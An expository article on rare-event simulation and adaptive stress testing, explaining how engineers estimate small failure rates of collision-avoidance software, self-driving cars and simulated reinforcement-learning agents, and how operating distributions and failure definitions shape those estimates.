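# Rare-event simulation and adaptive stress testing for estimating how often agents fail

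## What a failure rate is and why direct testing cannot measure a small one

Rare-event simulation is a family of statistical methods for estimating the probability of events that ordinary sampling almost never produces. Adaptive stress testing searches a simulator for the most likely sequence of events that makes a system fail. Engineers use both on autonomous systems that seldom fail, such as aircraft collision-avoidance software, self-driving cars, and reinforcement learning agents, which learn by trial and error from a reward signal.

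Estimating probabilities of 1 in 10,000 and below has become a large field of research in reliability engineering and system safety. *Estimation of Rare Event Probabilities in Complex Aerospace and Other Systems* (Morio and Balesdent, 2015) is a practical guide to it. *Accelerated Evaluation of Automated Vehicles Safety in Lane Change Scenarios* (Zhao, Lam and colleagues, 2016) applies some of the same techniques to cars and notes their earlier use in finance, insurance and telecommunications. Aviation researchers worked on the problem to check collision-avoidance systems, and NASA's Ames Research Center still works on it. *Adversarial RL-Informed Sampling* (Lipkis and Agogino, 2023), from Ames, describes direct sampling as inefficient when failures are rare. Work on self-driving cars and reinforcement-learning agents grew in the second half of the 2010s.

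### Runs, failures and the failure rate

A test needs a system under test and a simulator. The system under test is the agent or controller whose failures the testers want to find or count. The simulator is a program that computes how the surroundings respond to what the system does. One pass through the simulator is called a run, or an episode in reinforcement learning. When a run ends, a rule that the testers fixed in advance, called the failure predicate, determines whether it failed. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, a 2018 DeepMind paper, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues tested an agent that controls a simulated humanoid body and earns reward for standing up. Each run starts the body in a different standing pose and lasts at most 1,000 steps, and it counts as a failure if the head drops below 0.7 metres.

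In black-box validation, testers set the conditions and watch the outcome without needing to know how the agent works inside. Corso, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems*, write that this is often the only feasible option for large, complex systems, because mathematical proofs of safety are hard to scale to them. Other drivers can also cause a crash whatever a car's software does, so no car could meet a standard of "never crashes", but testers can still ask how often crashes happen.

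To ask that precisely, the tester has to say which runs count as ordinary. O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, simulated about 2 kilometres of highway in California, with one self-driving car among five other vehicles. Their simulator parameters were the vehicles' starting positions, angles and speeds, plus 404 numbers that shape how the other drivers behave. Write $X$ for one random draw of all the parameters, and $P_0$ for the operating distribution, the probability distribution that stands for real use. Then take a safety score $f$, a number that falls as a run gets closer to disaster. O'Kelly and colleagues used the shortest time to collision at any point in the run. With a threshold $\gamma$ on that score, the failure rate is

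$$p = P_0\big(f(X) \le \gamma\big).$$

The failure rate $p$ is the probability that a run drawn from the distribution of real use scores at or below the threshold. When the agent or its surroundings behave randomly, the same starting conditions can end well on one run and badly on the next, and $p$ averages over that randomness too.

The failure rate $p$ depends on people's choices as well as on the system. They choose the operating distribution $P_0$, usually from recorded data or expert judgement. They also choose the score, its threshold, and the simulator, which determines the score for any given $X$. When O'Kelly and colleagues raised the threshold on time to collision from 0.14 to 0.20, their estimate for the same driving software rose from about 12 failures per million runs to about 1,860. They also point out that $p$ is meaningful only insofar as $P_0$ can be estimated.

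### The cost of direct Monte Carlo

The obvious way to measure $p$ is to draw $N$ independent runs from the operating distribution and report the share that fail:

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\{f(X_i) \le \gamma\},$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{\cdot\}$ equals 1 for a failed run and 0 for any other. This is direct Monte Carlo; some authors call it naive, crude or vanilla Monte Carlo. Its average over many repetitions of the test is exactly $p$, whatever goes on inside the system. The trouble is the scatter around that average.

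Each run is a coin toss that comes up "failed" with probability $p$, and such a toss has variance $p(1-p)$. The mean of $N$ independent tosses has variance $p(1-p)/N$. The square root of that is the standard error, and dividing it by $p$ gives the relative error:

$$\frac{\sqrt{p(1-p)/N}}{p} = \sqrt{\frac{1-p}{Np}} \approx \frac{1}{\sqrt{Np}}.$$

The approximation holds because $1-p$ is almost 1 when failures are rare. Relative error is the right measure here because a small absolute error can still be large compared with a small failure rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100,000, a test that always reports zero has an absolute error of only 1 in 100,000, but it is useless because its relative error is 100%.

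The tester should expect to see $Np$ failures, so the precision of the estimate depends almost entirely on how many failures turn up. A relative error of 10% requires about 100 failures, however rare they are. If $p$ is 3.2 in 100,000, that takes about 3.1 million runs. If failures are ten times rarer, it takes 31 million. Halving the relative error quadruples the number of runs. These figures treat 10% as one standard error, which is a fairly loose standard. For a 95% confidence interval that extends only 10% either side of the estimate, the formula that Zhao and colleagues derive requires about 12 million runs.

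The results of O'Kelly and colleagues match this arithmetic closely. Their longest direct test, 1.3 million runs, gave a rate of 12.4 per million with a standard error of 3.1, or 25% of the rate. That rate implies about 16 failures, and $1/\sqrt{16}$ is 25%. A shorter test of 100,000 runs on the same system gave 20 per million with a standard error of 14.1, based on two failures.

Simulated runs are cheaper and safer than drives on a real road, and a cluster of computers can do many at once, but simulation doesn't reduce the number of runs needed. For the median humanoid agent that Uesato and colleagues tested, random testing would take 110,000 episodes on average, or about 77 hours, to find one failure. At that pace, collecting the 100 failures needed for a 10% relative error would take most of a year.

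### When the test finds no failures

Often a test produces no failures at all. The formula for relative error is then no help, but the result still gives an upper bound on $p$. If each run fails with probability $p$, the chance that $N$ runs all pass is $(1-p)^N$, which is very nearly $e^{-Np}$ for small $p$. We reject any rate that would make this chance less than 5%. Setting $e^{-Np} = 0.05$ gives $Np = \ln 20 \approx 3$, so after $N$ runs without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about $3/N$. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Showing that a rate is below 3.2 in 100,000 takes about 94,000 runs without a failure. That is far fewer than the 3.1 million above, but the true rate could be anywhere below the bound.

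Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation report, and concluded that demonstrating safety by test-driving would take millions of miles, if not billions. They compared against human drivers in the United States in 2013, who had 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. For a fleet that never fails, they use $C = 1 - R^n$, where $R$ is the chance of driving one mile without a failure, $n$ is the number of failure-free miles and $C$ is the confidence. Showing with 95% confidence that the fleet's death rate is no higher than the human rate takes 275 million miles without a death. The rule of three gives the same number, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is 275 million. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

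Kalra and Paddock also worked out what it would take to measure the fleet's rate and to show that it is lower than the human rate. All the figures assume 95% confidence.

| Miles a fleet must drive to show that its rate... | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| is no higher than the human rate, if it has no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| lies within 20% of the estimate, if it equals the human rate | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
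| is below the human rate, if it is truly 20% lower (with an 80% chance of detecting this) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The argument is much stronger for deaths than for crashes. A developer can drive a few million miles; Google's test cars covered about 1.3 million between 2009 and 2015, and fleets have driven far more since. For deaths, the fleet of 100 would need roughly 500 years to drive the distance in the bottom row, and detecting an improvement of 5% instead of 20% would take 215 billion miles.

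Even 275 million miles is an optimistic estimate of the testing needed. The figure is calculated so that a fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would have only a one in twenty chance of driving that far without a death. A fleet twice as safe would have about a one in five chance. Kalra and Paddock call the figure a lower bound for this reason. They also treat the human rate as known and fixed, although it had fallen from 1.73 deaths per 100 million miles in 1994, so the rate a developer has to beat could change during testing. The formula also assumes that every mile carries the same risk, which is doubtful when developers keep changing the software.

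Uesato and colleagues reach the same conclusion by weighing harms against benefits. If a car maker decides that one at-fault crash outweighs the benefits of 100 million faultless miles, the car is worth deploying only if it causes fewer than one crash per 100 million miles. To be reasonably confident of that, the maker must test-drive the car for at least 100 million miles. A car that causes exactly one crash per 100 million miles on average would still have a 37% chance of finishing a test of that length without causing one, so 95% confidence takes 300 million miles.

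The same calculation gives the chance that a test misses a failure. Uesato and colleagues' humanoid agent falls once in 110,000 episodes. A tester would need to run more than 300,000 random episodes to have a 95% chance of seeing it fall at least once, which is more episodes than its entire training took. Developers usually run far fewer episodes in evaluation than in training, so most of them would have recorded no falls and stopped testing.

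Another experiment in that paper shows how little a test with no failures can reveal about reliability. Uesato and colleagues took 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training and used random testing to pick the most reliable. In that testing, 36 of the 50 never failed, so the test could not rank those 36. The researchers later ran 160,000 episodes on each version to establish the true rates, and all but two of the 50 failed at least once.

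### Finding a failure and estimating a rate

A tester in this position can want two different things. One is an example: a set of conditions under which the system fails, so that engineers can study the failure and fix it. The other is the number $p$. Uesato and colleagues call these tasks failure search and risk estimation, while Corso and colleagues use the terms falsification and failure probability estimation. The textbook by Kochenderfer, Katz and colleagues, *Algorithms for Validation*, also lists them as separate techniques. (Corso and colleagues add the hunt for the most likely failure. It is a search too, but one that needs $P_0$ to rank what it finds.)

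A method that finds failures quickly can be useless for estimating how often they happen. Suppose the tester knew the chance that the agent fails from each starting condition. Uesato and colleagues show that the quickest way to produce a failure would then be to run the worst starting condition repeatedly. If the agent fails from it half the time, the search finds a failure after two runs on average. But the search results would look the same whether that condition comes up once in a thousand ordinary runs or once in a trillion.

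Estimating $p$ is also harder than finding a failure because the estimate has to include every kind of failure that contributes to $p$, while a search can stop at the first one it finds. An estimate that misses one kind of failure will usually be too low. *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024) reports that search methods tend to converge on a single failure, such as the most likely or the most severe. Estimation also takes more episodes. For the humanoid, direct Monte Carlo needed about 110,000 episodes on average to find one failure in the median agent, while Uesato and colleagues needed about 510,000 to estimate the failure rate within a factor of three 95% of the time.

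*Bayesian Safety Validation for Failure Probability Estimation of Black-Box Systems* (2023) argues for going straight to estimation. A method that estimates the failure rate has to find failures along the way and can then pick out the most likely of them, so one procedure gives the tester all of these results. This is true, but an engineer who only wants a bug to fix doesn't need the extra 400,000 or so episodes that estimation takes, and can use a search instead. Search results are a poor basis for comparing two designs, though. Zhao and colleagues object to worst-case testing for this reason, since a car with one dramatic but extremely rare weakness may be safer on the road than a car with a mundane, common one.

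The rule of three applies only when the tester draws the runs from the operating distribution. If a search algorithm picks 1,000 runs and none fail, the tester cannot conclude that $p$ is below 3 in 1,000, because all of them may come from a part of the parameter space where the system is safe.

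## The operating distribution a failure rate assumes

A failure rate holds only for the distribution the runs were drawn from, even when that is the operating distribution, and tests of ACAS X show how much the rate can change under another. ACAS X is the successor to TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that large airliners carry. Both systems track nearby aircraft and, some 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision, tell the pilot to climb, descend or hold a vertical speed. Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues (2018) report in *Adaptive Stress Testing* how often simulated encounters between aircraft ended in a near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

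| Encounter set | Simulated encounters | Near-collision probability, TCAS | Near-collision probability, ACAS X | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lincoln Laboratory model | 6.0 million | 2.2 in 10,000 | 1.7 in 10,000 | 20% |
| SAVAL | 75.2 million | 4.4 in 10,000 | 3.6 in 10,000 | 17% |
| SA01 | 100,000 | 4.1 in 100 | 1.9 in 100 | 54% |

Every row uses the same version of ACAS X, yet its rate on SA01 is 107 times its rate on the Lincoln Laboratory model. If every encounter counts equally, each row contains more than 1,000 near collisions, so chance explains very little of the difference.

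The difference comes from the kind of encounter in each set. SA01 is an aviation label for encounters in which TCAS should reverse an advisory, for example from climb to descend, but does so late or not at all. *Safety Analysis of Upgrading to TCAS Version 7.1* (Espindle, Griffith and Kuchar, 2009) links such encounters to pilots who respond late or ignore the advisory, and reports that the problem probably contributed to a near miss over Japan in 2001 and a fatal collision over Überlingen, Germany, in 2002. A rate of 1.9 in 100 on such a set is the conditional probability of a near collision, given that the encounter has already gone wrong in this way.

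Conditional rates add up to an overall rate only when the tester knows how common each kind of encounter is:

$$p = \sum_k P_0(\text{kind } k)\; p_k,$$

where $p_k$ is the failure rate within kind $k$. Suppose 1 in 100 ordinary encounters were of the SA01 kind. They alone would give ACAS X a near-collision probability of 1.9 in 10,000, which is more than its whole rate on the Lincoln Laboratory model. So if that model reproduces such encounters faithfully, they must be rarer than about 1 in 107. The same sum explains why the gain over TCAS runs from 17% to 54%: each set gives a different weight to the situations that ACAS X handles much better. If one design were better in some situations and worse in others, a change of weights could even reverse the ranking.

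How often encounters happen matters as well as their mix, and a failure rate per encounter doesn't measure it. Espindle and colleagues compared a model of US airspace with a European one and found that, without TCAS, similar fractions of encounters led to a near collision, 0.0030 in the US model and 0.0028 in the European. But US aircraft had one encounter every 61 flight hours, against one every 431 in Europe. That works out at one near collision per 20,000 flight hours in the United States and one per 155,000 in Europe.

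Testers also choose different encounter sets for different questions. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) measured safety on the Lincoln Laboratory model but nuisance alerts on more than 100,000 recorded encounters from 21 busy terminal areas. The recorded encounters are realistic, but they were included because TCAS had issued an advisory. The set therefore excludes encounters in which ACAS X would alert and TCAS would not, so it probably understates how often ACAS X alerts.

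### How engineers build an operating distribution

Kochenderfer, Espindle and colleagues built the Lincoln Laboratory model for the US Federal Aviation Administration and described it in *Correlated Encounter Model for Cooperative Aircraft in the National Airspace System* (2008). They used radar tracks from December 2007 to August 2008, covering about 24 million flight hours. A filter that roughly imitates TCAS's rule for issuing an advisory selected 393,077 encounters between pairs of aircraft, so the distribution already reflects the designers' idea of what counts as an encounter.

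*Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) describes how modellers extract variables such as altitude, speed and turn rate from each encounter and fit two Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a diagram of which variables depend on which, with a probability distribution for each variable given the ones it depends on. It preserves, for example, the tendency of aircraft at higher altitudes to fly faster. To create an encounter, the simulator draws a starting state for both aircraft from the first network, then uses the second to draw new values at each time step based on the current ones. Earlier models allowed each aircraft a single manoeuvre per encounter, while this one lets vertical rate and turn rate change at any moment.

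The model generates both tracks jointly because air traffic control often steers one aircraft in response to the other. For aircraft that fly by sight with no controller involved, other models generate the tracks separately and combine them. When data is too scarce, as with new types of aircraft, modellers rely on expert judgement.

A fitted model of traffic still leaves out some of the randomness in an encounter. In their stress tests, Lee and colleagues drew the pilots' intended manoeuvres from the Lincoln Laboratory model, but gave the aircraft noiseless sensors and had pilots obey every advisory after exactly five seconds, or three for a follow-up. Those choices are reasonable for a search, but in an estimate of the failure rate they would give zero probability to a pilot who responds more slowly. Blom, Hernandez Medel and colleagues similarly criticise existing validation methods for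 collision-avoidance systems for reflecting sensor noise and variation between pilots only to a limited extent.

For highway driving, O'Kelly and colleagues assumed a distribution for the starting states and learned the rest. They drew each starting value from a Beta(2,2) distribution, a symmetrical hump that falls to zero at both ends, stretched over a chosen interval. Each car starts between 80 and 120 metres along the road, within 25 centimetres of the centre of its lane, within 3.6 degrees of straight ahead, and at 10 to 20 metres per second, so a start at 21 metres per second has zero probability.

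O'Kelly and colleagues learned the other drivers' behaviour from public video of highway traffic, using generative adversarial imitation learning. This trains two neural networks against each other. One drives, and the other tries to tell its driving from the human recordings. A single trained network would give only one style of driver, so they trained several and fitted a multivariate normal distribution to their weights. The 404 numbers among the simulator parameters are the weights of the network's last layer, and each run draws a new set. There were fewer trained networks than weights, too few to estimate directly how all the weights vary together, so they used a statistical method that favours sparse solutions, in which most pairs of weights have no direct link. How often a reckless driver appears in the simulation therefore depends on a normal distribution over network weights, extrapolated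 from a small number of trained networks.

Zhao and colleagues wanted to model how human drivers cut in front of another car. They used a driving study in Ann Arbor, Michigan, where 98 cars carried cameras that measured the distance to vehicles ahead. From it they extracted 403,581 lane changes and kept the 173,692 in which the gap was closing. They then generated new lane changes in four steps:

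1. Draw the speed of the car that cuts in from the recorded speeds.
2. Draw the inverse of the gap from a Pareto distribution, whose tail shrinks slowly.
3. Draw the inverse of the time to collision from an exponential distribution, whose mean depends on the speed from step 1.
4. Calculate the speed of the following car from the other three numbers.

They used inverses so that small gaps would become large numbers, which puts the dangerous cases in the tail of the fitted curve.

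### How much the tail matters

Almost all failures come from the tail of the operating distribution, where there is the least data. Sarkar and Czarnecki (2019), in *A behavior driven approach for sampling rare event situations for autonomous vehicles*, point out that the available driving data often contain only typical behaviour.

For example, suppose a system has one parameter, drawn from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and fails whenever the parameter exceeds 4. Its failure rate is 3.2 in 100,000. If the true standard deviation is 1.2, the threshold is only 3.33 standard deviations from the mean, and the failure rate is 43 in 100,000, more than 13 times as high. With 50 recorded values, it is hard to tell the two cases apart, because the estimated standard deviation has a standard error of about 10%.

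More data would easily distinguish a standard deviation of 1 from one of 1.2, but estimating the failure rate takes more precision than that. Near this threshold, each 1% error in the standard deviation changes the failure rate by about 17%, so keeping the error in the rate to 10% takes roughly 14,000 recorded values, assuming the distribution really is normal. If one draw in 1,000 instead comes from a wider normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3, the rate rises to 1.2 in 10,000, nearly four times the original. A record of 1,000 values would contain about one of these draws, and two times out of three it would lie within 3 of the mean and look ordinary.

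Zhao and colleagues faced this problem when modeling the time to collision. A Pareto and an exponential distribution fitted the inverse values almost equally well. Their scores on the Bayesian information criterion, a standard measure of fit, differed by 0.23%, and the researchers chose the exponential for simplicity. But the two distributions diverge in the tail. With illustrative rather than fitted parameters, an exponential with mean 1 has a 4.5 in 100,000 chance of exceeding 10, while a Pareto with the same mean and a mild shape parameter of 0.1 has a 57 in 100,000 chance. The 0.23% difference may also matter more than it appears to, because statisticians judge this criterion by absolute differences. Ten points is already strong evidence, and with 173,692 events a gap of 0.23% could amount to hundreds of points.

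Resampling the recorded values avoids choosing a curve, but the simulator then never produces a value more extreme than the worst one on record. *Propagation of Input Tail Uncertainty in Rare-Event Estimation* (2024) examines how this affects estimates for failures that depend on the sum of many random inputs, and treats missing knowledge of the tail as the main threat to the estimate. The threat is more serious with heavy tails, because a single enormous input makes the sum large and the record may contain nothing of that size. With light tails, such as the normal distribution's, a sum usually becomes large because many inputs are each somewhat large, and records contain plenty of such values.

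Sarkar and Czarnecki use data from the same Michigan study to model a driver who chooses a speed and a gap with a probability that rises exponentially with how good the choice is for safety and progress. One parameter per goal sets how strongly the driver cares about it, and a negative value for safety gives a driver who prefers the unsafe choice. Rare behaviour then follows from a theory of how people choose, which makes it easier to interpret than a fitted curve. But the tail depends on the formula that scores each choice, which the researchers also had to choose.

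### Disturbances over time

A run lasts many time steps, and the simulator can draw a new disturbance at each one. Lee and colleagues assume that these disturbances are independent across time, with a distribution that depends only on the simulator's current state. The probability density of a whole sequence is then a simple product:

$$\prod_{t} p(x_t \mid s_t),$$

where $x_t$ is the disturbance and $s_t$ the state at step $t$. This makes the calculation easy, but it can badly understate failures that need a persistent error.

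Suppose a sensor has an error with standard deviation 1 at every step, and the system fails if the average error over 25 steps exceeds 1. If the errors are independent, they mostly cancel, so the average has a standard deviation of 0.2 and the failure rate is about 3 in 10 million. If each error instead has a correlation of 0.9 with the one before it, the distribution of any single error is unchanged, but the failure rate rises to about 8 in 100. Katz and colleagues note that collision-avoidance systems have errors that are correlated in time when an aircraft estimates another's bearing from its radio signal.

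The usual remedy is to include the persistent part of the error in the state, so that only the small change at each step is independent. The Lincoln Laboratory model does this by making each step depend on the last. O'Kelly and colleagues get a similar effect by drawing the drivers' 404 weights once per run, so an aggressive driver stays aggressive throughout the run.

### Reweighting old runs

When better data arrive, the tester doesn't have to repeat the simulations. Let $p_0(x)$ be the probability density of parameters $x$ under the old operating distribution and $p_1(x)$ the density under the new one. Each old run that failed now counts as $p_1/p_0$ failures instead of one:

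$$\hat p_{\text{new}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{p_1(X_i)}{p_0(X_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\{f(X_i) \le \gamma\}.$$

On average, this estimate equals the new failure rate, because multiplying by $p_1/p_0$ replaces the old density with the new one. The ratio is an importance weight, as in importance sampling, with the old distribution as the proposal.

If the standard deviation in the normal example rises from 1 to 1.2, reweighting counts a failure at $x = 4$ as 9.6 failures and a failure at $x = 5$ as 38. A test of 3.2 million runs produces about 100 failures and estimates the original rate with a relative error of 10%. Reweighting those failures estimates the new rate with a relative error of about 11% and takes only some arithmetic.

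Reweighting stops working when the new distribution is too different from the old one. Above a standard deviation of about 1.41, the variance of the reweighted estimate is infinite. The formula still returns a number, but a few extreme runs dominate it, and most tests give an estimate that is too low. Reweighting also cannot supply situations that the old distribution ruled out, so O'Kelly and colleagues' runs could never give the crash rate for a road where cars start at 25 metres per second.

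Testers who know only the failure rates for groups of runs can use a rougher version, which can also check Espindle and colleagues' comparison of US and European airspace. They use the risk ratio, which is the probability of a near-collision with TCAS divided by the probability without it. Against an intruder without TCAS, TCAS version 7.0 had a risk ratio of 12.5% on the US model and 23.1% on the European one. They attribute the difference partly to climbing and descending aircraft, whose altitude is harder for TCAS to predict. In the US model, 60% to 75% of aircraft fly level, compared with 35% to 55% in the European one.

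Their US results give a risk ratio of 10.8% for level intruders, who made up 70% of the total, and 16.1% for the rest. Changing the share of level intruders to 45% gives

$$0.45 \times 10.8\% + 0.55 \times 16.1\% = 13.7\%.$$

This sum is approximate, but with the US shares it gives 12.4%, close to the reported figure. Even if no intruder flew level, the result would be 16.1%, far below 23.1%. So the share of level intruders can explain only part of the gap. Espindle and colleagues mention other possible causes, including the larger proportion of traffic near airports in the European data. Reweighting corrects only for differences the tester has identified and measured.

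### Bounds over a set of distributions

A tester who doesn't trust any single distribution can choose a set of plausible ones and report the highest failure rate among them, which is called a distributionally robust bound. The simplest way to build the set is to vary one uncertain parameter. If the standard deviation in the normal example could be anything from 1 to 1.2, the bound is 4.3 in 10,000, but it holds only if the true distribution is normal.

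A broader set allows any shape that is close enough to $P_0$. A common measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ over draws from the new distribution. For a given limit $\eta$ on the divergence, the worst distribution makes every failing run more likely by one common factor and every passing run less likely by another. The highest possible failure rate $q$ therefore depends only on the original rate $p$ and on $\eta$:

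$$q \ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p} = \eta.$$

The tester can compute this bound without another simulation, but it is often too pessimistic to be useful. The normal distribution with standard deviation 1.2 has a divergence of 0.038 from the standard normal. A divergence limit just large enough to include it gives a bound of 0.8%, about 260 times the original rate, although the wider normal raises the rate by a factor of only about 13. The bound also falls little when the system improves. If engineers cut the failure rate under $P_0$ by a factor of 100, the bound would fall only from 0.8% to 0.44%.

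Testing the system on several distributions that each represent real operating conditions is often most informative. Holland and colleagues did this when they used the European model as an additional safety check on ACAS X. This approach gives several failure rates, each with a clear meaning, though it doesn't guarantee safety.

### When the distribution is wrong

O'Kelly and colleagues accept that their failure rate is only as accurate as $P_0$, but argue that their sampling finds dangerous scenarios efficiently even when $P_0$ is wrong. They are largely right, because whether the car crashes in a given run depends on the car and the simulator, not on the probability $P_0$ assigns to that run. Engineers can therefore study the crash and fix its cause even if $P_0$ is wrong.

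If $P_0$ is wrong, the estimated failure rate can be too high or too low by a large factor. O'Kelly and colleagues suggest using each scenario's likelihood under $P_0$ to decide which failures to fix first, but a wrong $P_0$ can also put a crash that is common in real operation near the bottom of that list.

The search also depends on $P_0$. For numerical stability and to keep the drivers realistic, O'Kelly and colleagues let the average of each driver weight move by at most 0.01 from its value under $P_0$, and kept the starting states within the original intervals. Their search can make dangerous scenarios more frequent, but it stays close to the traffic they assumed. If real drivers behave quite differently from those in the video, the search may miss the crashes those drivers would cause.

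## How failure is defined and what the definition leaves uncounted

A failure rate depends on how failure is defined as much as on the distribution of operating conditions. Innes and Ramamoorthy (2024), in *Adaptive Splitting of Reusable Temporal Monitors for Rare Traffic Violations*, simulated a self-driving car that has to change lanes on a motorway to get round a stationary obstacle. The other vehicles behaved the same way in every run, and only the errors of the car's object detector varied. The researchers estimated from 100,000 runs how often the car broke each of four rules based on the Vienna Convention on Road Traffic.

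| Rule | Runs that break it, per 100,000 |
|---|---|
| Keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead | 910 |
| Don't hold up traffic by driving too slowly | 360 |
| Don't brake harder than necessary | 200 |
| Don't drive faster than the traffic in the lane to the left | 4.8 |

The same car in the same traffic has failure rates that differ by a factor of 190, depending on which rule defines failure. If breaking any of the rules counts as a failure, the rate is somewhere between 910 and 1,475 per 100,000, because one run can break several rules. The rate also depends on choices within each rule. When another vehicle cuts in, for example, the car has a set number of seconds to restore the safe distance, and allowing more time would lower the failure rate.

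### Events, thresholds and formulas

The simplest definition of failure is an event that either happens or doesn't, such as a car hitting something or a simulated humanoid falling over. In aviation the usual event is the near mid-air collision, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same moment. Aircraft that pass 510 feet apart at the same altitude don't count.

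Events like these work well as definitions of failure because a computer can read them directly from the simulator's state. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that "the car drove correctly" is much harder to check. In their example, a self-driving car runs a red light to escape an out-of-control truck behind it, and nobody gets hurt. Whether this is a failure depends on how much the car endangered other people and on what exceptions the rules allow, and people disagree about both.

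Their alternative is the threshold on a run's shortest time to collision. At any moment, the time to collision is the distance to another vehicle divided by the speed at which that distance is shrinking:

$$\mathrm{TTC}(t) = -\frac{r(t)}{\dot r(t)},$$

where $r$ is the distance and $\dot r$ its rate of change, which is negative when the vehicles are getting closer.

Testers can also write the predicate in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about how quantities change over time. Corso and colleagues note that ordinary language can express more, but that formulas are less ambiguous and a computer can evaluate them efficiently. The requirement that two aircraft never have a near mid-air collision becomes

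$$\Box\,\neg\,(d_h < 500 \;\wedge\; d_v < 100),$$

where $d_h$ and $d_v$ are the horizontal and vertical separation in feet, $\Box$ means "at every moment", $\neg$ means "not" and $\wedge$ means "and".

Such a formula also yields a score, called its robustness, which is positive if the run satisfies the formula and negative if the run violates it. The calculation works from the inside out:

1. Each comparison scores its margin, so $d_h < 500$ scores $500 - d_h$ and $d_v < 100$ scores $100 - d_v$.
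2. "And" takes the smaller of the two scores.
3. "Not" reverses the sign, which gives $\max(d_h - 500,\; d_v - 100)$.
4. "At every moment" takes the lowest value over the run:

$$\rho = \min_t \max\big(d_h(t) - 500,\; d_v(t) - 100\big).$$

If two aircraft are 300 feet apart horizontally and 60 feet apart vertically at their closest point, the robustness is −40, because 40 more feet of vertical separation would have prevented the near collision.

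The robustness can rank safe runs oddly. Two aircraft that pass 900 feet apart at the same altitude score 400, while two that pass with one 450 feet directly above the other score 350, so the vertical pass ranks as closer to failure. But a pilot climbing at the 1,500 feet per minute that a standard advisory requires takes 14 seconds to change the vertical separation by 350 feet, whereas an airliner covers 400 feet horizontally in about a second. A small difference in timing could therefore turn the horizontal pass into a near collision. Corso and colleagues warn that variables with large values can dominate the robustness. Rescaling them helps but requires knowing their ranges.

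Temporal logic also distinguishes safety properties from liveness properties. A safety property requires that some bad event never happens, and a single run can show that a system violates it. A liveness property requires that some good event eventually happens, and no finite run can refute it because the event might still happen later. Testers add a deadline so that a finite run can show a violation. Corso and colleagues give the example of a vehicle that must come within 10 feet of its goal within the next 100 seconds. Without a requirement of this kind, a car that never leaves its parking space would be counted as having no failures.

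### Why rare-event methods need a graded score

Most methods for finding or counting rare failures start with runs that all pass, so they need a way to tell which runs came closest to failing. O'Kelly and colleagues drew runs in batches of 5,000 and used each batch to decide where to sample next. Their direct test put the failure rate at about 12 per million, so a first batch from the operating distribution would have a 94% chance of containing no failures. If each run were recorded only as a pass or a failure, that batch would usually give the sampler no information about where to look. If each run is scored by how close it came to failing, there is always a closest 1%, and those 50 runs show which starting positions and driving styles bring the cars close together.

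Lee and colleagues use a score in a similar way. Their search algorithm receives a reward for causing a near mid-air collision and a penalty equal to the miss distance when it doesn't. If no such distance exists, they use a large constant penalty instead, but they report that a suitable distance can greatly speed up the search.

Ideally, the score falls below its threshold in exactly the runs that fail. The miss distance that Lee and colleagues chose, the straight-line distance between the aircraft at their closest point, doesn't meet this condition. Two aircraft separated by 400 feet horizontally and 90 feet vertically are 410 feet apart, and this counts as a near mid-air collision. Two aircraft that pass with one 150 feet directly above the other are much closer, but this doesn't count. The mismatch does little harm because the 500-and-100-foot rule still defines failure and the distance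 only guides the search, though a poor guide can slow the search down.

### When the score is also the definition

O'Kelly and colleagues also used the score to define failure, so any quirk in the score changed the failure rate. They measured time to collision from the centre of the self-driving car to the edge of the other vehicle. The simulator registers a crash and ends the run when the two bodies touch, so even a crash has a time to collision above zero, by an amount that depends on which part of the car is hit.

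If a car is 4.8 metres long and 1.8 metres wide, the edge of a vehicle hitting it from the front or rear is 2.4 metres from its centre, while the edge of one hitting it from the side is only 0.9 metres away. At the same closing speed, the side impact therefore scores less than half as much. To reach the strictest threshold of 0.14 seconds, a rear-end crash needs a closing speed of about 17 metres per second, and a side impact needs about 6. All the cars in this scenario travel in the same direction and start at 10 to 20 metres per second, so a closing speed of 17 from behind would be very unusual. O'Kelly and colleagues report that sideswipes were frequent among their dangerous events for this reason.

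The paper estimates the probability of a very low time to collision, which includes some near misses and leaves out some serious crashes. A rear-end crash at a closing speed of 10 metres per second would score 0.24, so it would not count as a failure at any of the thresholds between 0.14 and 0.20 that the paper used for one of its two driving programs. The example videos include crashes that scored 0.30, 0.42 and 0.56, all above the highest threshold tested, 0.25. They also include a crash and a near miss that both scored 0.23, so no threshold could separate them.

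Their simulator already detects crashes, so they could have counted those and used time to collision only as a guide. They also point out that a tester can easily replace the score with another definition of time to collision or a temporal-logic formula. Engineers would have reason to, because a sampler that follows this score will mostly show them sideswipes, which they may then spend their time fixing.

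### Competent pursuit of the wrong goal

A better score would fix the sideswipe problem because everyone agrees that a rear-end crash is a failure. But some failures involve no physical accident.

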